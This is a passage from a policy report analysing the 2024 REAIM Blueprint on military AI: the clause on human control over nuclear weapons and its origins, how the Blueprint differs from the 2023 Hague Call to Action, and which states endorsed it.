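The words "especially crucial" express a view about what matters, which is weaker than a promise. The Blueprint uses "commit" elsewhere, but only for further talks and cooperation. Paragraph 5 opens with "stress", and the nuclear clause does not identify who must maintain human control. A government that endorsed the Blueprint and then let software order a launch would contradict a judgement it had publicly supported, but would not break a pledge made in Seoul.

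The Blueprint defines neither "control" nor "involvement". In ordinary use, people control a process if they can direct or stop it, and are involved if they take any part in it. An officer who reads out what a screen shows is involved but has no control, so the clause calls for more than a human presence, though how much more is unclear. Paragraph 9(e), on military AI in general, calls for "appropriate" involvement. The nuclear clause omits that qualifier, which makes it look slightly stricter. Su, Chernavskikh and Wan of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) nevertheless conclude in *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) that the text leaves the meaning of "control and involvement" open. A later SIPRI report, *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (2025), found no shared understanding of "human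 control" or similar terms and described this as an obstacle to common rules.

"Informing" covers the steps before a decision, such as detecting a missile, judging whether it is a threat and listing possible responses. "Executing" covers the steps after it, such as sending the order, checking that it is genuine and launching. The word "all" allows no exceptions within these two groups, but "critical" limits them to the actions that matter most. A workable test would count an action as critical if a mistake in it could change whether, when or against whom a government uses nuclear weapons. The Blueprint contains no such test, so each state can decide for itself which actions are critical.

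"Sovereign decisions" are those that a nuclear-armed state makes on its own authority, without giving other countries a say. The phrase does not specify who must decide, so a president acting alone would satisfy the clause, as would a committee or a general with delegated authority. Su and colleagues point out that nuclear-armed states have different arrangements for authorising use and differ in how much they disclose about them.

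"Employment" means use, and does not include possession, deployment or upkeep. Su and colleagues at one point paraphrase the clause as covering decisions on "deployment", which would wrongly include decisions about where to station weapons.

The clause does not mention AI. Read literally, it applies to any form of automation, including simple software from the 1980s. The Blueprint's lack of a definition of AI therefore matters less here than elsewhere, although a government could argue that the whole document is about AI.

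### How press reports changed the meaning

The Blueprint calls for human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions concerning nuclear weapons employment". The news agency AFP quoted this clause on the day governments adopted the Blueprint, but left out the words from "critical" to "decisions". AFP's opening sentence was accurate, since it referred to humans making the key decisions on nuclear use. But the headline on the version that Fortune published, *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024), misrepresented the clause as a ban.

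GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment* (2024) used the same shortened quotation and described the text as a promise to keep nuclear weapons "solely in human control". Computing's *China refuses to sign agreement on AI control of nuclear weapons* described the clause as a call for human involvement in all nuclear-related decisions.

Without "critical", the clause seems to cover every task connected with nuclear use, however minor. The cut also removed "informing", the word that shows the clause applies to warning and analysis as well as to the launch order. Requiring people to take part in a task does not exclude software from it.

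Some news reports had already made the same mistake in February 2023, when the United States proposed nearly identical wording in its Political Declaration. DefenseScoop's *US trying to get other countries to agree to eschew AI* reported that the provision would keep AI from any involvement in the use of nuclear weapons. Gizmodo's *The U.S. released a vague, toothless 12-point political declaration on military AI* extended human control to all actions concerning nuclear weapons. The Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence should not control nuclear weapons use, officials say* was more careful, quoting the sentence in full and keeping the words "actions critical" in its opening line.

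### Where the wording came from

The core of the clause first appeared in *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States*, a July 2022 working paper by France, the United Kingdom and the United States. They wrote it for that year's review of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which recognises five nuclear-weapon states and obliges its other members not to acquire such weapons. They said that "we will maintain" human control and involvement, and described this as long-standing policy. The paper does not mention AI. The three governments presented the commitment as one of several measures that the review conference could endorse, so they already hoped that other states would adopt it.

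The US Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review*, a public statement of nuclear policy released in October 2022, contains a close variant of the clause. It commits the United States to keeping a human "in the loop" for actions critical to informing and executing the President's decisions to start or end nuclear use. According to an interview in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, the officials who drafted and approved the review wanted it to address AI, and the sentence went into a paragraph about unintended escalation. That paragraph does not name AI either.

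In February 2023, the United States included the wording in the first version of the Political Declaration, changing "we will" to "States should". Inside Unmanned Systems' *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy* lists it among the guidelines announced in The Hague. The revised version of November 2023 omitted it. The Lieber Institute's article on the Declaration, co-written by an official who helped develop the Declaration, reprints all ten measures of the revised text, and none concerns nuclear weapons.

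There are two accounts of why. Su and colleagues cite Under Secretary of State Jenkins, who said at the launch of the revised version that talks with allies had suggested AI in nuclear forces needed "much more discussion". Depp (2024) writes in *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* that many signatories did not want to legitimise nuclear weapons by agreeing to constrain them, but he does not name a source. The two accounts are compatible, since governments with that objection would have been unlikely to agree to the sentence without further talks.

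The objection is easier to understand coming from a state that wants to abolish nuclear weapons, because agreeing on how a government should decide to use them may seem to accept that it could properly do so. The ICRC has said it is "extremely doubtful" that anyone could ever use nuclear weapons in accordance with international humanitarian law. The Blueprint's closing words on a world free of nuclear weapons probably answer this concern, because they let a government support human control without accepting the weapons themselves. Neither the US review's sentence nor the one in the 2022 working paper includes such a qualification, though the three governments discussed disarmament elsewhere in their paper.

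| Document | Date | How it introduces the requirement | Human role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working paper by France, the United Kingdom and the United States | July 2022 | "we will maintain" | Control and involvement |
| Nuclear Posture Review by the US Department of Defense | October 2022 | "will maintain" | A human "in the loop" |
| Political Declaration, first version | February 2023 | "States should maintain" | Control and involvement |
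| Political Declaration, revised version | November 2023 | No nuclear clause | None stated |
| Blueprint | September 2024 | "especially crucial to maintain" | Control and involvement |

France, Britain and the United States had already made a firmer statement about their own nuclear forces in 2022, so the Blueprint added little to it. The Blueprint's clause addresses more countries but uses a weaker verb. Its main effect was to gain wider support for the wording.

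In the 2022 working paper, the three governments also committed to giving leaders "sufficient time to gather information and consider courses of action in a crisis". The Nuclear Posture Review has almost the same phrase in the paragraph that ends with the human "in the loop". The Blueprint repeats the requirement for human control, but it also omits this commitment on time.

### Four test cases

*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (Shanahan, 2025) describes how US military doctrine divides nuclear command and control into five functions. Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. The first function, force management, includes training, deployment and maintenance. Planning produces the options for nuclear use, and situation monitoring gathers information about threats and possible targets. Decision-making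 covers the consultation on whether to use the weapons, and force direction carries out the result. Other nuclear-armed states organise this work differently, but the list helps to show which parts of it the clause covers.

The clause excludes an AI that authorises a launch. Strictly speaking, it covers the steps before and after a decision and assumes that a government makes the decision itself. But if software chose to attack and sent the order, nobody would control the execution. A leader could not satisfy the clause by switching on an automatic retaliation system during a crisis and arguing that a human had decided in advance, because people also have to control and take part in the launch when it happens.

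A system that launches unless someone stops it is harder to judge. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* distinguishes a person "in the loop", who must authorise an attack, from a person "on the loop", who can only intervene to stop it. Suppose software will launch in five minutes unless an officer cancels. The US review's wording rules this out if "in the loop" has its 2012 Pentagon meaning. Under the Blueprint, a government could argue that the officer is involved, and is in control because they can cancel the launch. This would be a poor argument, since the launch would go ahead without approval if the officer fainted or lost the connection, but the text does not clearly exclude it.

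The clause allows an AI to classify early-warning signals if people stay involved and in control. For example, a satellite might detect a burst of heat, and software might label it a missile, a space rocket or a forest fire. The label informs any decision that follows, and it is critical because a wrong label could start a nuclear war. To comply, a state could have an analyst examine the original data and compare it with radar before anyone passes on a warning.

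Suppose the software examines 10,000 bursts of heat a year. Even if it mistakes only one in 10,000 for an attack, it will raise about one false alarm a year. No state has used nuclear weapons in war since 1945, so any alarm of a nuclear attack since then would have been false. Analysts might come to ignore the system, which is also dangerous.

SIPRI also warns of the opposite error, in which software misses a real attack. If the software labels a missile as a fire, the analyst may never see the signal. Any of the other 9,999 labels could therefore be critical, even though each may look like routine sorting. The state could have people check a sample of what the software discards, but it is not clear whether the clause requires this.

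The clause also permits an AI that drafts strike options, provided that people control the drafting. In peacetime, many people would normally see the result. According to the US Department of Defense, the President approves guidance on nuclear use, the Secretary of Defense reviews and approves every plan, and lawyers check that the plans comply with the law of armed conflict. Software could suggest targets at the start of that process without replacing anyone in it.

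An attack would leave no time for most of those checks. *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Kimball, 2026) describes how leaders could receive a menu of "adaptive targeting" responses devised by algorithms. A president would still choose, but might never learn of an option that the software had left out, such as waiting for a second radar report. If no planner had checked the menu, the state would not have met the clause's standard, even though a human made the final choice. It is less clear how the clause applies to smaller tasks, such as calculating flight times for a plan that officers wrote themselves.

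Kimball, who heads the Arms Control Association, wants states to completely rule out AI-assisted software for selecting nuclear targets, which the Blueprint does not do.

The clause generally does not apply to an AI that schedules maintenance. US doctrine counts maintenance as part of nuclear command and control, but replacing a pump on a missile is not a critical step in deciding to use the missile or in carrying out that decision. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) gives predictive maintenance, which estimates when parts will fail, as an example of work that AI could make more efficient. The clause might still apply if the software's output could affect a decision on nuclear use, for example if it took two warning radars out of service during a crisis or wrongly reported that half a country's submarines could not sail.

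The word "critical" is hardest to apply to systems outside the nuclear forces. Shanahan writes that the US Air Force alone owns more than 100 systems for nuclear command, control and communications, and that many conventional sensors and networks feed into them or could. For example, an intelligence officer might use a language model to summarise reports on a rival's troop movements. Someone else might put the summary into a briefing that leads a president to expect an attack. Nobody may have thought of the model as part of a nuclear system, and the president may not know it was used. On a broad reading, the clause covers the summary because it helped to inform the president's decision. A government that prefers a narrow reading could say that only the final assessment was critical.

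US commanders evidently see a substantial role for AI. Shanahan quotes General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, which is responsible for the country's nuclear forces, as telling senators in March 2025 that the command would use AI to "enable and accelerate decision-making". Cotton added that AI would remain subordinate to human authority. Kimball reports that a year later, Cotton's successor told Congress that AI was "now integral" to the command's mission. Neither statement shows that AI helps to issue nuclear warnings. In September 2025, Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear-armed state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear communications systems or formal decision-making procedures, but he thought it was almost certain to spread into neighbouring systems.

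### Whether human control means much when time is short

A state could keep a person in charge and still leave that person little real choice. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Failures of Biden's Nuclear Posture Review* calculates that a US president could have ten minutes between the first warning of incoming missiles and their explosion. Officers would have to explain what the sensors had detected, and the president would have to question them, consider the options and give an order, which would leave no time for anyone to redo the analysis.

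Automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much and agree with it without thinking, makes the problem worse. Shanahan expects it to be particularly strong when people are under extreme stress, have little time and face ambiguous information. If a screen shows a 97 per cent probability of attack and ranks three responses, the president may accept the first, and the officers in the room may be unable to offer an independent opinion because they have seen only the same screen. A human would formally have made the decision, but the software would have largely determined it. Kimball concludes that a human in the loop is necessary but clearly not sufficient. The Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* (2024), published two months after the Seoul summit, similarly argued that the main international initiatives did not adequately address the risk that decision-support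 systems could lead to nuclear escalation.

The ten-minute case is extreme. The US Department of Defense wrote in 2022 that there would be time for full deliberation in the most plausible scenarios. It also stated that US forces could withstand a first attack, so a president would not have to launch on a warning alone. The Union of Concerned Scientists welcomed that position but objected that the United States still keeps its forces ready to launch within minutes. AI might give leaders more time to think by analysing signals sooner. Shanahan accepts that better early warning could be stabilising, but he expects the risks to outweigh the benefits if AI greatly speeds up nuclear decisions or reduces the human role in them.

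Supporters of the Blueprint's wording can reply that it already covers more than the person who gives the final order. Later in 2024, the US and Chinese presidents affirmed human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons". A state could satisfy that narrower commitment with a fully automatic warning system and a leader who approved whatever it reported. The Blueprint's clause also covers the warning, because the warning informs the decision. The word "involvement" also requires people to take part at that stage, when they may still be able to catch an error.

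This reply is convincing about which steps the clause covers, but it does not settle how much the people involved must be able to do. In the European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* (2026), Nikita Gryazin proposes that, at a minimum, leaders should know when an assessment comes from AI, be able to challenge its assumptions and level of confidence, and have the authority and time to disregard it. Most of this fits a reasonable reading of "control", and paragraph 9(f) supports it by calling for relevant personnel to be able to understand and trace what AI produces, but nothing in the Blueprint guarantees that leaders will have enough time to disregard an assessment.

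The Blueprint does not mention automation bias either, though the revised Political Declaration mentions it in its measure on training. A state that wanted to put the Blueprint's nuclear clause into practice could start with exercises in which the warning software is sometimes wrong, to see whether its officers notice before the ten minutes are up.

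## How does the Blueprint differ from the text agreed in The Hague?

Governments presented the Blueprint as "building on" the Call to Action, which they had issued at the first summit on 16 February 2023. The Blueprint is much more specific about law, weapons and procedures, but it leaves out several of the Call's practical warnings, and its paragraph on data is weaker.

### What the Call to Action contains

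REAIM's Call to Action has an introduction and 25 paragraphs. In the introduction, governments said AI lets armed forces use huge quantities of data and make better decisions. They were also concerned that AI systems might be unreliable, that it might be unclear who is liable for mistakes, and that a conflict might escalate unintentionally. They therefore said armed forces should use AI responsibly and in full accordance with international legal obligations.

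The first 16 paragraphs mostly record points of agreement, and seven of them begin with "We recognise". Governments admitted that they could not fully foresee the effects of military AI (paragraph 3) and wanted to understand it better, including through some "myth busting" (paragraph 4). They also agreed that risks vary with the type of AI and the military setting (paragraph 7), and that developing countries in particular need international exchange to benefit from AI and deal with its risks (paragraph 15).

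The last nine paragraphs, under the heading "Our call to action", contain most of the requests. Governments invited states to build knowledge through research and training courses (paragraph 18) and to develop national frameworks, strategies and principles (paragraph 19). They also asked researchers for practical solutions and asked companies to share their good practices. Their own firmest commitment was to continue the global dialogue (paragraph 17).

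Just Security's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit* (2023) identifies two goals in the Hague text, continuing dialogue and sharing knowledge, and calls it "relatively unspecific regarding concrete measures". Lawfare, a US publication on law and national security, also found that the text mainly urged governments to acknowledge AI's growing military importance. Both judgements are fair for the text as a whole, but paragraph 10, on data, is an exception.

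The words "weapon", "control", "judgement" and "ethical" do not appear anywhere in the Call to Action. All four are in the Blueprint.

### The two texts side by side

The numbers in the table refer to paragraphs.

| Subject | Call to Action | Blueprint | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction | None | 5 | New |
| International law | Introduction, 10, 17 | Introduction, 7, 9(b) | Seoul names the UN Charter, humanitarian law and human rights law |
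| Principles | Scattered (6, 12, 13) | 9 | Seoul gathers six in one list and adds to them |
| Human responsibility | 6 | 9(c) | A promise of effort becomes an absolute statement |
| Human oversight | 12 | 9(e) | Seoul adds judgement and control over force, but drops the limits of human overseers |
| High-impact uses | 7 | 4 | Seoul names five |
| Risks to stability | Introduction, 1 | 3 | Seoul adds an arms race, miscalculation and a lower threshold for conflict |
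| Testing | 8 | 10 | A warning about too little testing becomes a list of procedures to discuss |
| Legal review and confidence-building measures | None | 11 | New |
| Pace of adoption | 8 | 12 | Seoul drops the warning about moving too early or too late |
| Data | 10 | 17 | Mechanisms that "should be established" become a subject for discussion |
| Companies and researchers | 16, 17, 21 to 24 | 11, 20 | Separate appeals become general invitations |
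| Other diplomatic processes | 5 | 19 | Seoul names them |

### What governments added in Seoul

The most visible additions are in paragraph 5. *Sixty countries endorse ‘blueprint’ for AI use in military; China opts out* (Lee, 2024) highlights two: the need to keep AI from helping to spread weapons of mass destruction, and human control over the use of nuclear weapons. The nuclear clause covers only the actions critical to a decision on nuclear use. The Call to Action has no such clause and does not address the subject, although the United States included a nearly identical sentence in the Political Declaration it launched at the Hague summit.

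The legal additions create no new duties, but naming the UN Charter, humanitarian law and human rights law makes some arguments easier. If an army used facial recognition at a checkpoint and kept the pictures of everyone who passed, critics could cite paragraph 7 of the Blueprint, which mentions human rights law. Under the Call to Action, they would first have to show that governments meant "international legal obligations" to include human rights law. Paragraph 7 also applies to developing and deploying AI, not just using it.

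Most of the six principles in paragraph 9 of the Blueprint have some precursor in the Call to Action. The Call to Action mentions human responsibility, safeguards, and the need for personnel to understand their systems, but in separate paragraphs and without calling them principles. The Blueprint adds that military AI should be ethical and human-centric, and that personnel should be able to explain and trace its outputs.

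*Global powers are grappling with ‘responsible’ use of military AI* (Assaad, Sanders and Liivoja, 2024) distinguishes two meanings of "responsible AI". Some researchers mean technology that is itself fair and free from bias, and others mean responsible practices in designing, developing and using it. The paper places the Blueprint in the second group. This is largely right, although principle 9(a) describes the applications themselves as ethical. The Call to Action also belongs there, since it refers throughout to the responsible use of AI.

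In The Hague, governments recognised a need to assess the risks of different applications but did not say which ones mattered most. In Seoul, they listed five high-impact applications in paragraph 4 of the Blueprint. However, they mentioned assessing risks only in the introduction, and did not ask anyone in the numbered paragraphs to assess the five.

The Blueprint also describes the dangers to international stability more fully. The introduction to the Call to Action already mentioned escalation, and the Blueprint adds an arms race, miscalculation and a lower threshold for conflict.

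Paragraph 11 introduces legal reviews and confidence-building measures. In *Lessons from the EU on Confidence-Building Measures around Artificial Intelligence*, Romansky (2025) traces confidence-building measures to the Cold War, when states voluntarily told each other about major military activities and let the other side observe them. Romansky distinguishes measures that deal with capabilities, such as agreements to exchange data, from those that deal with behaviour, such as crisis hotlines. For example, a state might warn its neighbour before an exercise with 200 autonomous drones, so that the neighbour does not mistake it for an attack. Paragraph 11 encourages states to develop confidence-building measures but does not suggest any.

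Paragraph 19 places REAIM among the other efforts to govern military AI. In 2023, Just Security had found the relationship between the Call to Action and the Political Declaration unclear because neither text mentioned the other. More initiatives followed, and just before the Seoul summit, Sweijs and Romansky (2024), in *International Norms Development and AI in the Military Domain*, counted seven international initiatives on the subject. In an op-ed published by HCSS, a co-chair of the Global Commission highlighted the Blueprint's call for such efforts to complement each other. But governments did not divide the work among these initiatives, so paragraph 19 does not help a foreign ministry with few diplomats decide which meetings to attend.

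### Human responsibility and human oversight

The Call to Action says governments "will work to ensure that humans remain responsible and accountable for decisions" involving AI (paragraph 6). The Blueprint acknowledges that humans remain responsible for the use and effects of AI, and that responsibility "can never be transferred to machines" (paragraph 9(c)).

The Seoul wording is stronger in two ways. It is absolute, whereas a government could honour the Hague wording by trying and failing. It also covers the effects of using AI, not only decisions. For example, if the software on a supply drone failed and the drone crashed into a house, the Seoul wording would apply, but a government could argue that the Hague wording did not because nobody decided to hit the house.

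But the Hague wording has the advantage that governments promised to do something, so a parliament could ask its defence minister what the ministry had done. Principle 9(c) describes how things are and gives nobody a task. If an army cannot establish who was responsible for a strike, it has failed to hold anyone responsible, even though it has not transferred responsibility to a machine. The closest the Blueprint comes to a remedy is in paragraph 10, where governments agreed only to discuss "clear accountability frameworks".

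The change on oversight is also mixed. Paragraph 12 of the Call to Action refers to "appropriate safeguards and human oversight", which could mean little more than an officer monitoring a system or reviewing its results the next day. Principle 9(e) of the Blueprint adds measures on human judgement and control over the use of force, which is more demanding even though it is qualified by the vague word "appropriate".

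At the end of the Hague paragraph, governments said that oversight must take account of "human limitations due to constraints in time and capacities". They accepted that a person may be present and still be unable to provide that oversight, like the intelligence officer with 20 seconds for each building or the president with ten minutes to decide on a nuclear response. The Blueprint contains the standard a government could use to show that its officers had a real say over targets, but it has no equivalent of this reason for doubting that standard.

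The paragraph on training changed in a similar way. In The Hague, governments wanted research, education and training on how far users rely on AI, to avoid an "undesirable effect", which is close to a description of automation bias. In the Seoul text, "comprehensive training programs" is one item in a list, and the concern about reliance is gone. Under Principle 9(f), personnel should instead be able to trust the outputs.

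### What governments left out in Seoul

In paragraph 8 of the Call to Action, governments acknowledged that an army that adopts AI too slowly may be at a military disadvantage, and that one that adopts it without enough research, testing and assurance may cause harm by accident. For example, an army that waits five years for drone-detection software may lose soldiers to drones that its guards never saw. If it installs the software after only a few summer trials, it may discover in winter that it cannot tell a drone from a bird in falling snow.

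Paragraph 12 of the Blueprint replaces this dilemma with an assurance that work on responsible AI does not hamper innovation. This keeps some of the worry about falling behind but omits the warning about haste. The issue still came up at the Seoul roundtable, where Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, warned about leaving systems unused and called for thorough risk assessments by teams of AI experts and military personnel, Daum reported. No public record explains why governments dropped the passage. Paragraph 12 may have been easier to agree on because it contains no call for armies to slow down.

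The Blueprint cut more from the paragraph on data than from any other. In The Hague, governments affirmed that armed forces should collect, use, share, archive and delete data in ways consistent with international law and the relevant data standards. They also said that mechanisms to protect data and ensure its quality "should be established" from the early design phase, including for AI training data. A procurement officer could turn that into a contract clause requiring a supplier to document its training data before the army signs.

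The Blueprint is weaker than the Call to Action on data governance, although RSIS describes it as a step up overall. In Seoul, governments acknowledged only that they needed "further discussions" on the subject. They kept a list of stages, from data collection to deletion, but removed the references to law, the early design phase, data quality and training data. The secrecy of military data may be one reason, but the data was no less secret in 2023.

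The Blueprint also says less about companies and researchers. Paragraph 17 of the Call to Action notes that AI is developed mainly in the civilian sector. The Call to Action then calls on companies to support responsible military use and share their good practices, within the limits of national security and commercial secrecy, and asks universities and think tanks to study how people and machines work together. The Blueprint has a single clause inviting industry, academia, civil society and international organisations to take part in the efforts described in paragraph 11, for example by circulating case studies. The Call to Action closes by inviting "all stakeholders worldwide" to join, while the Blueprint invites states to join and says that others are welcome to "support and associate with" the text.

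The change was awkward because companies build the systems. According to Carnegie Council, Alexi Drew, a technology policy adviser at the ICRC, remarked that companies were selling these systems just outside the doors of the summit. *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance* (Afina, 2026) reports that participants in the 2025 regional consultations increasingly saw structured engagement with industry as necessary for putting the principles into practice.

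### Whether the Blueprint was more "action-oriented"

On the day they adopted the Blueprint, government representatives called it more action-oriented than the Call to Action. Lee's first Reuters report that day described its guidelines as "more practical". Brekelmans said the Blueprint took further concrete steps, including laying out what kind of risk assessments states should make, setting important conditions such as human control, and showing how states could take confidence-building measures.

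Only the second example matches the wording of REAIM's Blueprint. It does not describe any kind of risk assessment, and it encourages confidence-building measures without explaining how to take them. Brekelmans may have been thinking of his own speech, which was more specific about risk assessments.

A fairer test is whether a defence or foreign ministry could read a paragraph and know what to do next. Six of the 20 paragraphs pass:

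- Paragraph 6: tighten security and controls so that irresponsible actors cannot obtain harmful military AI.
- Paragraph 8: write a national strategy, policy or law.
- Paragraph 10: set up testing, monitoring, training and oversight.
- Paragraph 11: create a legal review procedure, propose a confidence-building measure and exchange good practices.
- Paragraph 16: cooperate on capacity-building, for instance by paying for officials from another country to attend a course.
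- Paragraph 17: write rules for handling military data.

Four more paragraphs are partly usable. Paragraph 4 indicates which applications to examine first, and paragraph 5 sets a standard for nuclear-armed states but no procedure. The principles in paragraph 9 on safeguards, human involvement and explainability could become contract requirements, but the one on ethics could not. Paragraph 20 calls for more dialogue, which any ministry can provide.

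The other ten paragraphs (1 to 3, 7, 12 to 15, 18 and 19) state values, describe benefits and risks, or restate existing law, so a ministry could agree with all of them without changing what it does.

Three of the Blueprint's six practical paragraphs were not new. In The Hague, governments had already encouraged national strategies and capacity-building, and they had been firmer about data than they were in Seoul. The claim therefore depends mainly on paragraphs 6, 10 and 11. Paragraph 10 has the longest list of practical measures, but governments committed only to discussing how to develop them. Neither text includes a deadline, a budget or a named body to do the work.

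Even so, an official writing a first policy on military AI could use the list in paragraph 10 as a table of contents, with a chapter each on testing, accreditation, monitoring, training and accountability. The Call to Action offers such an official much less, so the Blueprint is a better guide to what a national policy should cover. But it gives no help with how to test a system or how good the results must be.

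South Korean officials made more modest claims. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs called the Blueprint a "declarative document" with a roadmap for establishing norms. In his closing remarks, Cho said the focus would now be on turning principles into concrete actions and developing implementation measures, so he evidently did not think the Blueprint had done this. Afina likewise describes the Blueprint's specific aim as identifying key principles.

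Before the Seoul summit, Rosen had suggested at Carnegie Council that states compile what they know about military AI, including case studies of responsible use, and develop joint interpretations of how international law applies to particular uses. Governments mentioned case studies in paragraph 11 of the Blueprint but left them mainly to companies, academics and other organisations, and they did not propose any joint interpretation of the law. James Black of the research institute RAND Europe told the summit that "we are still in the problem-finding, not problem-solving, phase".

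Giacomo Persi Paoli, who heads UNIDIR's work on security and technology, told Lee that the Blueprint was "an incremental step forward" and that going too fast could put many countries off. A text with testing standards and deadlines would probably have lost some of the 61 endorsing states. China, which had supported the vaguer Call to Action, still did not endorse the Blueprint. In the 2026 text, REAIM participants declared that it was time to take steps towards "operationalization" of the principles in both earlier documents.

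## Which states endorsed the Blueprint, and which did not?

Sixty-one states endorsed the Blueprint, according to the South Korean Ministry of Foreign Affairs' summary of the summit, which does not list them. Government statements, press reports and research commentaries identify 15: Australia, Brunei, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Pakistan, the Philippines, Singapore, South Korea, Sweden, Switzerland, Ukraine, the United Kingdom and the United States. The Netherlands almost certainly endorsed it too, since it co-hosted the summit and its defence minister promoted the text.

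According to Daum, the ministry supplied nine of the 15 names. The Readable's *Full statement* (2024), which reproduces the text South Korea released, adds Australia. Kenyan Foreign Policy's *Kenya Backs ‘Blueprint’ for AI Use in Military* (2024) adds Kenya, and research institutes in Canada and Singapore name the other four. The 15 are not a representative sample, because a ministry promoting its own summit would mention its best-known supporters.

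The table sets them beside the complete list of Call to Action endorsers that the Government of the Netherlands (2023) published after the Hague summit. A state that appears only in the middle column, such as Germany or Chile, may also have endorsed the Blueprint.

| Region | Call to Action, 2023 (all 57) | Blueprint, 2024 (15 of 61) |
|---|---|---|
| Europe | Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Cyprus, Czech Republic, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, France, Germany, Greece, Italy, Latvia, Lithuania, Luxembourg, Malta, Moldova, Montenegro, Netherlands, North Macedonia, Norway, Poland, Portugal, Romania, Serbia, Slovakia, Slovenia, Spain, Sweden, Switzerland, United Kingdom | France, Sweden, Switzerland, Ukraine, United Kingdom |
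| South Caucasus and Türkiye | Armenia, Azerbaijan, Georgia, Türkiye | None identified |
| Middle East and North Africa | Iraq, Jordan, Kuwait, Morocco, Palestine, Qatar, Tunisia, Yemen | None identified |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | Rwanda, Zimbabwe | Kenya |
| Asia-Pacific | Australia, China, Japan, Malaysia, Mongolia, Singapore, South Korea | Australia, Brunei, Japan, Pakistan, Philippines, Singapore, South Korea |
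| Americas | Canada, Chile, Ecuador, El Salvador, United States | Canada, United States |

The Blueprint ends by inviting more states to join, so the total could have grown after the summit. RSIS still wrote of "more than 60 countries" in January 2025, which suggests that few others had joined by then.

### Who joined and who left after The Hague

Ten of the 15 known endorsers had also supported the Call to Action. The five that had not were Brunei, Kenya, Pakistan, the Philippines and Ukraine.

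Two states are known to have endorsed the Call to Action but not the Blueprint. They are China and Malaysia, though Malaysia's status is known only up to January 2025. If the other 55 states on the Dutch list all endorsed the Blueprint, South Korea's total of 61, a net gain of four, must include six newcomers, one more than the five. If any of those 55 dropped out, there were more newcomers.

Kenya's support mattered to the organisers because only two sub-Saharan countries had endorsed the Hague text. Kenya had since co-hosted the African consultation and the summit itself. Its defence minister, Soipan Tuya, later called the country "steadfast in her commitment to implementing" the Blueprint, in a post quoted by ADF Magazine, a publication of the US military's Africa Command. Ukraine endorsed the Blueprint while using AI-enabled drones against Russia. *A Coruña Declaration* (Spain's Ministry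 of Foreign Affairs, 2026) lists 45 endorsers of the 2026 text, including all the known newcomers except Brunei.

Two errors recur in accounts of the 2023 endorsements. A Reuters report, carried in 2026 by the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, says China was not among the roughly 60 nations that endorsed the texts in The Hague and Seoul. China did not endorse the Seoul text, but it is on the Dutch government's list of states that endorsed the Call to Action in The Hague. Some online accounts also count Russia as an endorser of the Call to Action, but it is not on that list.

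### Allies of the United States

Eight of the 14 known endorsers other than the United States are US treaty allies. Canada, France, Sweden and the United Kingdom belong to NATO, and Australia, Japan, the Philippines and South Korea have separate defence treaties with the United States. The other six are Brunei, Kenya, Pakistan, Singapore, Switzerland and Ukraine. The US government had designated Kenya and Pakistan "major non-NATO allies", a status that makes military trade easier but does not commit the United States to defend them.

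The complete list from 2023 shows more clearly how far the process depended on American allies. Of the 57 endorsers, 29 were NATO members or, like Finland and Sweden, about to join. With Japan, South Korea and Australia, the United States and its treaty allies made up 32 of the 57, more than half. This helps explain why some governments saw REAIM as a Western project, even though countries far from the alliance, such as China and Zimbabwe, had also endorsed the text.

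### The nuclear-armed states

Four of the nine nuclear-armed states endorsed the Blueprint, including its clause on human control over the use of nuclear weapons.

| State | Call to Action, 2023 | Blueprint, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| United Kingdom | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| France | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Pakistan | Did not endorse | Endorsed |
| China | Endorsed | Attended but did not endorse |
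| India | Did not endorse | Attended but did not endorse |
| Israel (undeclared) | Did not endorse | Attended but did not endorse |
| Russia | Not invited | Not invited |
| North Korea | Did not endorse | No report of attendance or endorsement |

The United States, the United Kingdom and France had written the core of the nuclear clause in 2022, so Pakistan was the only nuclear-armed state to become a new supporter of the clause through the Blueprint. Its rival India did not endorse the Blueprint. In a crisis, each country would want to know whether people were checking the other's missile warnings, but only Pakistan had publicly endorsed this standard in Seoul.

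### The figure of about 30 non-endorsers

The summit drew 96 countries and the Blueprint received 61 endorsements, which would leave 35 states that attended without endorsing it. Lee reported for Reuters that "roughly 30 nations" had sent a government representative but did not back the document. Others repeated the number, and the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *U.S.-China Competition Looms Large* (2024) omitted "roughly".

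The two numbers probably come from different counts. The figure of 96 covers all participants, including academics and company staff, whereas South Korea's Ministry of National Defense counted delegates from 90 countries. Subtracting the 61 endorsers from 90 leaves 29, close to Reuters' figure. The other six countries may have been represented only by people from outside government. Some of the 96 may not have been states, since *CISS Experts Attend the Second REAIM Summit* (2024), from the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing, refers to "96 countries and regions".

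This explanation is uncertain. According to Lee's first report that day, all 96 nations had sent government representatives, which would put the number of non-endorsers back at 35. The subtraction also assumes that every endorsing state attended. If three had endorsed without attending, 32 of the 90 attending states would not have endorsed. "About 30" is reasonable as a rough estimate.

About 100 countries took part in the summit, but only 61 are known to have supported the Blueprint. Another mistaken claim, that about 100 countries agreed to it, probably comes from the AFP report that Fortune published, which says that officials at a summit involving "nearly 100 countries" adopted the text.

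Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, did not seem surprised by the division. He told Reuters that "we will never have the whole world on board" and that how to deal with countries that did not comply was a complicated dilemma.

### Why states stayed out

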